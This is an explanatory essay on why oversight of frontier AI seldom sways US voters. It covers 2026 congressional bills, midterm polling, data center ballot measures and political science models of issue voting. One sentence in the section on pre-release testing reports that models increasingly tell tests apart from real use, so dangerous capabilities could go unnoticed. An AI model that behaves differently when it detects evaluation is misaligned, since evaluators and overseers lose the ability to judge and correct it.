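# Why advanced AI rarely becomes an electoral issue, and what follows for oversight

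## What makes something an electoral issue

An electoral issue is a public matter that can help decide who wins office. Most of what governments do never becomes one. Citizens have views, sometimes strong ones, on bank supervision and aircraft safety, but they vote on prices, taxes or immigration. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has so far been similar. Most people say they worry about it and want government to regulate it, yet few vote based on candidates' positions on how government should control the most capable models.

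AI featured in the US midterm elections of November 2026, when candidates fought over data centers (the large computing sites that train and run AI models), electricity bills and the power of technology companies. But in one postelection poll, AI ranked last among the things that drove votes. The word "AI" covers several issues that play out quite differently in elections, and control of the most capable models is only one of them.

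### Frontier AI and its oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and analyze, whereas a chess program can only play chess. There is no agreed test for which models count as frontier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on such models, included a model if there was good reason to believe it could pose severe risks to public safety. It acknowledged that the category changes over time and that none of the legal definitions it considered seemed fully satisfying. More recent definitions are based on capability. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by a team of independent experts, describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet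 Conference, a Beijing-based international body, also uses capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to build it.

Oversight is public power to learn about, test, restrict or stop the development and release of frontier AI. It comes down to a fairly short list of decisions, which three current proposals in the US Congress illustrate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes these as the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it run a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on almost everything else.

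One decision is how to test models before release, and especially who should do it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and again before public release. The other two bills rely on independent verification organizations to check a developer's work. In either case, someone has to judge how far to trust a test that finds no problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

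In 2025 California passed SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, which requires developers to tell the authorities when a system fails or someone misuses it. The law also makes developers publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares with California's. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

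A licensing law goes further than a reporting law because a company must wait for approval before releasing its model, instead of releasing it and then informing the government of certain things. The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime. The White House currently reviews models before release under Executive Order 14409. That framework is voluntary on paper, but Hashim and colleagues think a licensing law would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced an August 2026 letter in which five Democratic senators complained that this review was unpredictable and its standards opaque.

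Lawmakers have also proposed powers to stop a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer if catastrophic risk was imminent, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary (2026), and would have set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The SAFE AI Act would let the secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, though most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which no earlier bill had tackled directly.

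Finally, someone has to settle which level of government makes these decisions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September 2026 Senate draft paired the power to block models with federal preemption, which would have overridden state AI laws. The three newer proposals leave stronger state laws in force.

### Opinion, concern and the vote

A person can tell a pollster with little effort that the government should test powerful AI models before release. Fewer people are concerned about an issue than have an opinion on it. According to the political science site Good Authority, people who find an issue personally important think about it more often, look for information on it and are potentially more likely to vote on it. Voting on an issue is rarer still, since it means passing over a candidate the voter would otherwise prefer.

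Political scientists use the word "salience" to describe how much an issue matters to people, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. Pollsters often call an issue salient when many people begin to attach more importance to it. The stricter meaning, and the one that matters for elections, is the weight a voter gives an issue when choosing how to vote. Because voters have limited time and attention, an issue can gain weight only at the expense of others.

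The evidence that people can accurately report how much weight they give each issue when voting is discouraging. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison analyzed all the available data on importance and issue voting from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They concluded that the importance voters say an issue has for them plays an insignificant role in their vote decisions. Earlier studies had given mixed results. Glasgow (1999) found most survey questions then in use of little help in measuring the weights, and instead inferred them from how voters ranked their options. Perhaps people do not vote on the issues they call important, or perhaps they do and the questions are too crude to detect it. Either way, a poll in which a majority calls AI very important is weak evidence of how many votes AI will change.

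Researchers who studied American voters in the 1950s found that many people with an opinion on an issue could not correctly say where the two parties stood on it. Such voters cannot use the issue to choose between the parties, however much they care about it.

### Four tests

A matter is an electoral issue when it passes four tests:

- Voters weigh it when they choose.
- Parties differ on it.
- Campaigns talk about it.
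- Winners act on it.

Voter concern, party disagreement, campaign attention, influence on the election result and effect on policy can each occur without the others. Voters may care a great deal about something the parties generally agree on, such as safe drinking water, but that agreement gives them no reason to prefer one party to the other. Campaigns may spend money on a theme that voters don't care about. A party may also win on a promise and then drop it, so that the issue helps choose the government but has no effect on policy.

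Legislative action alone is weak evidence that something is an electoral issue. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, but a legislature can do that because a few members took an interest or because few people objected. The last test requires action by people who campaigned on the issue and expect voters to remember it.

### A simple model of the choice

The standard way to make the first two tests precise is the spatial model of voting, which goes back to the economist Anthony Downs in 1957. Later theorists extended it to several issues at once. The model places voters and parties on a scale for each issue, and a voter prefers the party that is closer overall, counting distance on important issues more heavily. In the usual form, the voter's utility for a party is

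U = − Σ wᵢ (vᵢ − pᵢ)²

where vᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, pᵢ is the party's position, and wᵢ is the weight the voter gives that issue. The sum runs over all issues. Because of the minus sign, the best possible score is zero, for a party that agrees with the voter on everything. Squaring makes large disagreements count disproportionately: a party seven points away loses 49 times as much as a party one point away.

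Suppose there are two issues, the economy and AI control, each on a scale from 0 to 10. On AI control, 0 means leaving developers alone and 10 means the strictest oversight. A voter is at 5 on the economy and 9 on AI control. Party A is at 6 and 2, and party B is at 7 and 8. On the economy, the squared distance from the voter is 1 for A and 4 for B. On AI control, it is 49 for A and 1 for B.

Everything now depends on the weights, which add up to 1.

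| Weight on AI control | Weight on the economy | Score of party A | Score of party B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.00 | −4.00 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −3.40 | −3.85 | A |
| 3/51 (about 0.059) | 48/51 (about 0.941) | −3.82 | −3.82 | tie |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −5.80 | −3.70 | B |

If w is the weight on AI control, party A scores −1 − 48w and party B scores −4 + 3w. The scores are equal when w = 3/51, or about 0.06. Below that weight, the voter, who holds a near-maximal view on AI control, sensibly votes for party A, which opposes it, because the economy counts for so much more.

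The voter switches at such a low weight only because the parties are so far apart on AI. If party A moved from 2 to 6, its squared distance from the voter would fall from 49 to 9, and the voter would not switch until the weight on AI reached 3/11, or about 0.27. If both parties were at 2, each would lose the same amount on AI control and party A would stay ahead by 3(1 − w), so the voter would choose A at any weight below 1 and be indifferent at exactly 1. Conversely, if the parties took the same position on the economy but still differed on AI, any weight on AI above zero would decide the vote.

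An issue can therefore fail to affect an election because voters give it very little weight or because the parties do not differ on it, and these two problems need largely different remedies. A movement that raises public concern may push the weight past 0.059, but if both parties stand at 2, it will not affect the vote until one of them changes position.

The model simplifies by assuming that voters know where the parties stand, which the surveys of the 1950s already put in doubt, and that they judge parties by closeness to their own position. In a rival account, the directional model, voters judge parties by which way they would move policy from where it is now. The difference could matter for frontier AI, on which US federal law is still thin. A voter at 5 on AI control, halfway between parties at 2 and 8, is indifferent between them on that issue under the closeness rule, but under the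 directional model might favor the party at 8 in the hope of some movement in that direction. Under either model, a voter has no reason to prefer one of two parties with the same position on an issue.

### The several issues inside "AI"

Describing the public argument about AI takes at least six scales, because a person's position on one does little to predict their position on the others. The example so far has used only one scale, for AI control.

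The data center issue is about land, water, electricity and who pays for new power lines, and local boards and state utility regulators decide much of it. The jobs issue is about which workers AI will displace and what employers or the state owe them. Children's safety centers for now on chatbots. Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026) announced a bill from a Democrat and a Republican that would require design guardrails and parental settings, so the parties can agree on a direction here. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio or images that show people doing or saying things they never did or said, raise disputes over consent, fraud and free speech. The dispute over corporate power is much older than AI, and AI companies are its newest target. The sixth issue, frontier oversight, involves tests, reports, licenses and the power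 to block a model. A voter may be furious about a data center down the road without ever having thought about any of these things, or may welcome the data center for its tax revenue and still want strict licenses for the models that run in it.

Data centers came closest to passing the four tests in 2026. Democratic Senate candidates consistently pressed their opponents on the subject in debates and advertisements, according to Roll Call's *Data center anxiety plays out in Senate campaign debates* (2026). In one Pennsylvania House race, the subject fitted well into an existing story. The Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement reminding voters of big companies that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess", and tied that history to data centers (Garekar, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and Sherrod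 Brown and Amy Acton in Ohio also campaigned against data centers.

It is less clear whether voters gave data centers much weight. *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (Turner Lee and West, 2026) treats them as a leading concern. *Environmental Group Bet on Data Center Backlash* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a report by the news channel MS NOW that data centers and AI may not rank among voters' top concerns, but that anxiety over electricity bills let Democrats connect them to the cost of living. Both accounts can be right if data centers gained weight through their connection to the cost of living, which already had a lot of weight. In the worked example, a promise to hold down power bills would move a party along the economic scale. At the weights in the table's second row, a squared point of distance on that scale counts nineteen times as much as one on the AI scale. However,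 the evidence is mostly press coverage of what candidates did, which shows that campaigns believed the subject would win votes but not that it did.

The difference between the parties was also smaller than the advertisements suggest. *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) found in July that the backlash did not map easily onto party lines, and *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) described opposition to data centers as uniting voters. The contrast was sharpest between the two candidates in a particular race. *'People really effing hate data centers'* (Gioino, 2026) reported the day after the election that some Republicans had moved toward the opponents of data centers, so the contrast probably narrowed during the campaign. Under the model, each such move made the issue less likely to change votes, even if voters cared about it as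 much as before.

The winners have yet to act because the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026), published two weeks after the vote, describes the pressure Democrats now face to deliver relief on power bills without stalling the AI investment that helps drive the economy.

Frontier oversight had no comparable place in the campaign. Seven weeks before election day, Congress was far from agreeing on any rules and President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A license for models does not appear on a household bill, so candidates could not easily tie it to the cost of living. The parties also did not offer voters a clear choice. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to Rep. Jay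 Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Two Democrats and a Republican are behind the SAFE AI Act. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, makes an argument either party could run on, that companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

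Advanced AI could still become an electoral issue. Hashim and colleagues expect it to be a very big deal in the 2028 presidential election, and they cite a poll in which voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. The poll measures opinion, but not how much weight voters would give a slowdown when choosing a candidate. A difference between the parties could emerge sooner. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, is still in talks with her but has not formally joined the revised version, and the MONITOR Act has no Republican backer either. If more Republicans decline to join these bills while Democrats sign on, voters will be able to choose between the parties on AI, however much weight they give the issue.

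## How much AI weighed in recent elections

Estimates of how many Americans voted on AI as an issue in November 2026 range from 1% to more than half. The low figure comes from a postelection poll about what drove people's votes, and the high one from exit polls about whether data centers were a factor. Both may be accurate, because the pollsters asked different questions.

### Worry about AI

From July 6 to 12, 2026, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked people how concerned they personally were about several economic issues, including AI. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy and another 31% were somewhat concerned. Pew put the AI question to a random half of its sample, 1,761 adults, which gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. More people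 were very concerned about AI than about job seekers being unable to find work (44%) or the stock market (18%), but many more were very concerned about the costs of health care (69%), food and consumer goods (66%) and housing (64%).

Pew asked about the economy, so its question fits the concerns of workers who expect AI to replace them. People who fear that developers will lose control of a powerful model might not see that as an economic concern.

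In September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (AP-NORC, 2026). In the results on AI, published in October, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

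The eight-in-ten figure on human control of AI is the closest of these to frontier oversight, and the hardest to interpret. Two weeks later, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities. People can call any number of things a priority when they do not have to give anything up, so the similar figures do not show that Americans care about human control of AI as much as they care about prices.

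### Importance to the vote

Pollsters can better gauge an issue's effect on elections by asking how much it matters to people's votes. AP-NORC did this on October 8–12 with 1,119 adults, and 35% named AI among the most important issues, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That was far behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran, which began in February (64%). Respondents could evidently name several issues, since the shares total more than 100%.

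Gallup surveyed registered voters from October 1 to 19 about how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and Iran led the list. EconoTimes reports that 30% rated data center construction extremely important, compared with 47% for Iran. That is a substantial share for an issue that hardly existed in national politics a few years earlier, though it concerns the construction of data centers, not the AI models that run in them.

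*Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults, completed the day before the election, that asked people both to rate the importance of issues and to choose their top one. Among registered voters, 42% said limiting the construction of data centers was very important or the most important issue, slightly more than the 38% who said the same about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, a subject that campaigns have spent heavily on. But when asked for the top issue in deciding how to vote, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which left at most 13% of voters for all other issues together, including data centers.

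### When voters can give only one answer

In May, Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, gave 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts a list of issues and asked which one was the most important for Congress to make a top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). Only 1% picked AI. Housing also got 1%, the conflict with Iran 2%, and government corruption 15%. In Pew's July survey, 64% were very concerned about the cost of housing, so AI is not the only concern that few people choose when they can pick only one. Many people worried about rent presumably chose a broader economic answer.

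By September the same organization found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but still far below the cost of living and jobs (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). The gap between May's 1% and September's 16% does not measure growth over the summer, because the May question covered different people and allowed only one choice. The rise since December is better evidence. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, similarly ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found it rising faster than any other.

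Poll results also depend on which issues the pollster lists. In July Pew asked one random half of its sample, 1,793 adults, to say in their own words which issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. The other half chose from a list of five issues and could write in another.

| Issue | Own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
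| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | not offered |
| Don't know or no answer | 27% | 2% |

Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) charts only the answers that reached at least 4% among registered voters, so AI does not appear in it. Listing health care as an option raised its share by 15 points. More than a quarter of the people asked to name an issue unprompted could not name one or did not answer, while nearly everyone could when Pew supplied the options. Pew's list did not include AI, and miscellaneous write-in answers came to only 3%. Some of the people who chose the economy from the list might have chosen AI if it had been listed, although few of Navigator's respondents chose it.

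In February Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters which of eight issues would matter most to their vote: the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes or climate change (*Questions*, 2026). AI was not an option, so respondents who intended to vote on it could not say so.

The postelection figure of 1% comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. In a webinar a week after the vote, its founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Mills's article doesn't give the sample size or exact wording, so it is unclear whether a voter angry about a data center would have picked "AI" or something else. In August, Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026) had named data centers among the forces shaping the midterm electorate,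 along with distrust and economic frustration. The 1% is consistent with Navigator's result in May, which makes it more believable, but neither figure measures how many votes AI changed.

### Why the answers differ so much

In the previous section's worked example, a voter who gave AI control a weight of 0.10 switched to party B, and one who gave it a weight of 0.05 stayed with party A, so AI changed one vote. If a pollster had asked for the most important issue, both would have named the economy, and the poll would have counted no AI voters. If an exit pollster had asked whether AI was a factor, both might have said yes, and the poll would then have counted two AI voters.

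When a poll question allows only one answer, the share choosing any secondary issue falls toward zero. Comparing AI with another issue in the same poll is one way to correct for this. The war with Iran is a convenient comparison because several pollsters asked about it.

| Pollster and date | What people chose or rated | AI item | War with Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% (AI) | 64% |
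| Gallup, October | Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data center construction) | 47% |
| Navigator Research, May | Single most important issue for Congress | 1% (AI) | 2% |

In each poll, the AI item drew about half to two-thirds as many people as the war, although the percentages differ enormously between polls. The comparison is rough because Gallup asked about data centers, Navigator asked about priorities for Congress, and rounding alone means that Navigator's ratio could be anywhere from a fifth to one. Still, Navigator's 1% for AI needs the same caution as its 2% for the war, which nobody would take to mean that voters did not care about the war.

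The political scientist Christopher Wlezien raised a different objection to single-answer questions in *On the salience of political issues* (2005). Researchers had long measured salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien argued that this confuses how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. A voter may care deeply about national defense but never name it because they think the country is well defended. When conditions get worse, more people name an issue even if its weight in their votes hasn't changed. Wlezien found that much of the change in these answers over time reflects changes in conditions.

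In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans very concerned about the price of gasoline rose from 34% in January 2026 to 56% in July, after the war had pushed prices up. Households needed gasoline just as much in January, but it was less of a problem then. Pew has also asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. In June 1998, 3% named foreign policy or terrorism. Four years later, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 26% did.

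Wlezien's objection could mean that polls understate how much frontier AI matters to voters, since a person who wants strict oversight but has not yet seen a catastrophe has little reason to call AI the country's biggest problem. It could also mean that polls taken after an alarming incident would overstate it, because people might name AI for a few months without changing their votes. The 2% figure from July 2026 is therefore a poor guide to 2028.

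Exit polls have the opposite weakness, because voters can easily agree that something was a factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed building one in their community. CBS concluded that this opposition helped Democratic candidates, since most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats.

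That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. If a large majority of all voters oppose data centers in a year when Democrats do well, most opponents could easily be Democratic voters even if the issue changed nobody's vote. Someone who had already decided to vote for a Democrat could also sincerely list data centers among the reasons. To show that the issue helped Democrats, a pollster would have to find people who would otherwise have voted Republican.

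Survey experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers show people pairs of invented candidates whose party and positions vary at random, then estimate how much each position affects the choice, so respondents never have to explain their choices. Such an experiment could include licensing of frontier models alongside taxes and immigration and estimate its weight directly, though only for invented candidates whose positions voters know perfectly.

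### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, some communities voted directly on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement that would have covered data centers and other developments. That result is weak evidence of support for data centers, since some voters may have objected to more red tape for the other developments.

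An issue with this record could still finish last among the things that drove votes, because people vote on a data center measure separately from the candidates. A voter can choose a candidate because of prices and then vote against a data center on the same ballot, and a lifelong Republican can do this without helping a Democrat. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions.

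Measures are more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so the contests are not a random sample of the country. But national polls also show opposition. EconoTimes reported that 72% of the 1,202 adults in Quinnipiac University's September 24–27 poll opposed an AI data center in their community, while 21% supported one. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for statewide moratoriums softened when companies promised to pay for the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage.

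Concerns about electricity bills, water and noise would apply to any large industrial building, but Persily argued that wider anxieties about AI also affected how people saw the facilities. Buchanan heard focus group participants call them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some apparently wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI was doing than about a feeling that they were losing control of their world. If they are right, the ballot measures gave people a rare chance to vote on a more general unease. But a town can only refuse the building, so we can't infer from the results what its residents think the government should do about AI models.

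### Support for regulation

When asked directly, Americans favor AI oversight by margins that few other policies reach. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 91% considered AI guardrails important and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. It also found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. According to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, people worried much more about other people using AI to do harm than about future AI threatening humans.

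The 86% is more informative than the 91% because the question included a possible downside, "even if they slowed development". Many respondents probably didn't see it as much of a downside, since about two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast and may welcome a slowdown. A harder test would mention consequences that respondents dislike, such as higher prices, fewer jobs in their state or losing ground to China.

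Support for regulating AI extends beyond the United States. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne study conducted with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of those surveyed, 70% said AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. The questions covered AI in general, so they do not separate frontier models from, for example, bank software that approves loans. They also measured what people wanted from government, not how they would vote.

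None of these polls isolates frontier oversight as a reason to vote. The closest result is also from Quinnipiac. In late September 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). This ties a policy to a choice of candidate, but "guardrails" could mean a license for the most capable models or parental controls on a chatbot. Preferring such a candidate is also different from leaving one's party to vote for them, and much of the 71% would have to do that before the preference changed an election result.

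### Elections outside the United States

Voters elsewhere have given AI no more weight. The clearest case is the European Union, whose Parliament approved the AI Act less than three months before the European elections of June 2024. The Act was the most comprehensive AI law at the time and includes obligations for the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In the Parliament's postelection survey, the topics that most often motivated people to vote were rising prices and the cost of living (42%) and the economic situation (41%). There is no sign that voters rewarded or punished anyone for the Act.

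In Germany's federal election of February 2025, the pollster Infratest dimap asked voters which issue had played the biggest role in their decision. Social security and internal security each drew about 18%, and immigration and economic growth about 15% each. AI was not among the leading answers. As with the American polls, the question allowed only one answer, so AI may still have had some small weight.

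Japan is a partial exception. Team Mirai, a party founded by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 with more than 2% of the proportional vote, and 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Its main appeal is its aim of using technology to improve politics and public services. Some of its supporters clearly weighed AI when they voted, but they wanted more use of it, and the campaign did not center on control of the most capable models.

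### Which AI issues voters weighed

Of the six issues grouped under "AI", data centers have the strongest case for passing the first of the four tests, that voters weigh an issue when they choose. Three in ten registered voters called data center construction extremely important to their vote, and over half of those who voted in 2026 called data centers a major factor. The issue probably carried modest weight in most races for office, since so many Republicans who opposed data centers stayed with their party. It may still have swayed some voters who were nearly indifferent between the candidates.

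It is harder to judge how much concern about AI and jobs affected votes. Voters give the economy more weight than any other issue, and 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote in Hartig (2026), *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*. If someone blames AI for low wages or a lost job, pollsters will record that as a vote on the economy. Mamo heard young union members in Michigan worry about what AI would do to the careers they were starting, but that is anecdotal, and the polls do not show how much of the economic vote was about AI.

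Corporate power matters to voters in its own right, and some of that concern now extends to AI companies. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 93% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans thought it inappropriate for billionaires to spend tens of millions of dollars to influence elections. A voter who dislikes technology companies for these reasons might welcome strict oversight of their models, or might just want them to pay more tax.

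None of the figures above separates out children's safety or deepfakes, so there is no basis for saying that either passes.

On present evidence, oversight of frontier AI does not qualify as an electoral issue. When voters could give only one answer, 1% or 2% named AI or technology of any kind, and only a fraction of them can have had oversight of frontier models in mind. AP-NORC's 35% is a higher upper limit, but it includes everyone concerned about AI for any reason, such as jobs or electricity bills. A small group can matter in a close race, since the margin would change by two points if 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other. But the polls do not show whether the people who care most about frontier AI would switch, or whether they already support the candidate they prefer on that issue.

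## Why worried voters seldom vote on frontier AI

About eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but few of them seem to choose a candidate for that reason. Political scientists had several explanations for this kind of gap long before AI became a public concern. Events in 2026 can help test the premises of each one.

### Limited attention

One explanation is that people can follow only a few public problems at a time, and they follow the ones that look pressing or interesting now, however much harm others might do in twenty years. If so, a problem whose worst harms lie in the future will get short bursts of attention at best, and those bursts will rarely coincide with an election.

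Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described how such a burst runs its course in five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first a problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public takes little notice. Then, often after a dramatic event, people discover the problem and feel confident that society can solve it. Next they realize how much a solution would require, including what they would have to give up themselves. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored and another problem takes over. In the last stage few people think about the problem, though the agencies that governments set up during the enthusiasm keep working.

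Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle, namely those that hurt a minority much more than most people, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and have no lasting power to entertain. Frontier AI fits the first two descriptions fairly well. It has directly injured few people so far, and Americans are using AI more even as their views of it sour, according to a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll. The third fits less well, since films have featured machines that escape human control for decades.

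Concern about AI has so far mostly risen, without the later fall that the cycle predicts. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% over the same period. Limited attention may explain why voters put prices and a war ahead of AI in 2026, but not why a concern that has lasted and grown still affects so few votes.

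The cycle matters to supporters of oversight because governments tend to do most of their organizing around a problem when public concern peaks or shortly afterward. Laws passed then can outlast the interest that produced them.

### Easy and hard issues

Voters may also neglect frontier oversight because the issue is difficult. *The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (Carmines and Stimson, 1980) distinguishes easy issues from hard ones. An easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy rather than the means, and has long been on the political agenda. People can respond to it from the gut, whereas a hard issue requires them to work out which policy would produce the result they want. For the 1972 presidential election, the paper treats racial desegregation as the easy issue and withdrawal from Vietnam as the hard one. It found that people who voted on the easy issue were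 no more sophisticated than people who did not vote on issues at all. An easy issue can therefore sway the whole electorate, while a hard one sways mainly the people who follow politics closely.

Frontier oversight looks like a hard issue on all three counts. The first state law aimed specifically at it dates from 2025. The subject is technical enough that the AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group that commissions polls, explained government testing to people before asking whether they favored it. It told them that federal experts had been testing the most advanced models before release to see whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The current disputes are also about means. Nearly everyone wants AI to stay under human control, but lawmakers disagree over whether government employees or private verifiers should check the models. To form a view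 on that, a voter has to understand, for example, that a verifier paid by the developer has a reason to grade leniently.

But the subject has an easy version too. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% supported a guaranteed off switch for AI, which anyone can picture. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Data centers show how quickly a new issue can become easy. In September 2025, 44% of the public favored building them and 42% were against, according to a Heatmap poll that Turner Lee and West cite. Within a year, candidates were attacking each other over data centers.

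One of the main questions in Cizmar's (2011) doctoral dissertation on Carmines and Stimson's theory is whether an issue's difficulty can be changed. If politicians can make an issue easier by how they talk about it, then some of the difficulty of frontier AI results from their neglect rather than causing it. Difficulty is a good explanation for why voters ignore the choice between two testing systems, but a weaker one for why they do not reward a candidate who simply promises to keep AI under control.

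### Tracing a harm to a politician

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argues that voters can punish a member of Congress for a bad policy only if they perceive its effect, link that effect to something the government did, and see their own representative's part in it. Legislators who expect voters to fail at any of these steps can safely ignore what voters want.

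*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) explains what makes it easier for voters to notice a policy's effect and link it to government. An effect is more visible when it falls on a concentrated group all at once, and when the people affected can talk to each other, as the neighbors of a toxic dump can. The link to government is easier to see when there are fewer stages and uncertainties between a law and its result. Manufacturers see directly how a tariff affects their profits, but consumers who pay more because of the same tariff seldom blame trade policy. Arnold also stressed the role of an instigator, someone who tells voters about the harm and names the person responsible.

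A data center that raises electricity bills meets all three conditions well. The bill arrives every month. Local officials issue the building permits and state governments grant the tax breaks, so voters can connect the facility to a public decision and an opponent can name the person who made it. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers". Husted had supported tax breaks for them as lieutenant governor. Other advertisements blamed Governor Greg Abbott for the growth of data centers in Texas, according to PBS News. Abbott had welcomed the industry a year earlier, but in August he paused new construction.

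Voters do not have to be right about who is to blame. Hamel (2024) points out in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* that what counts is whether people perceive the government to be responsible. Electricity bills rise for many reasons, including the price of fuel, and a voter may blame a data center for an increase that would have happened anyway.

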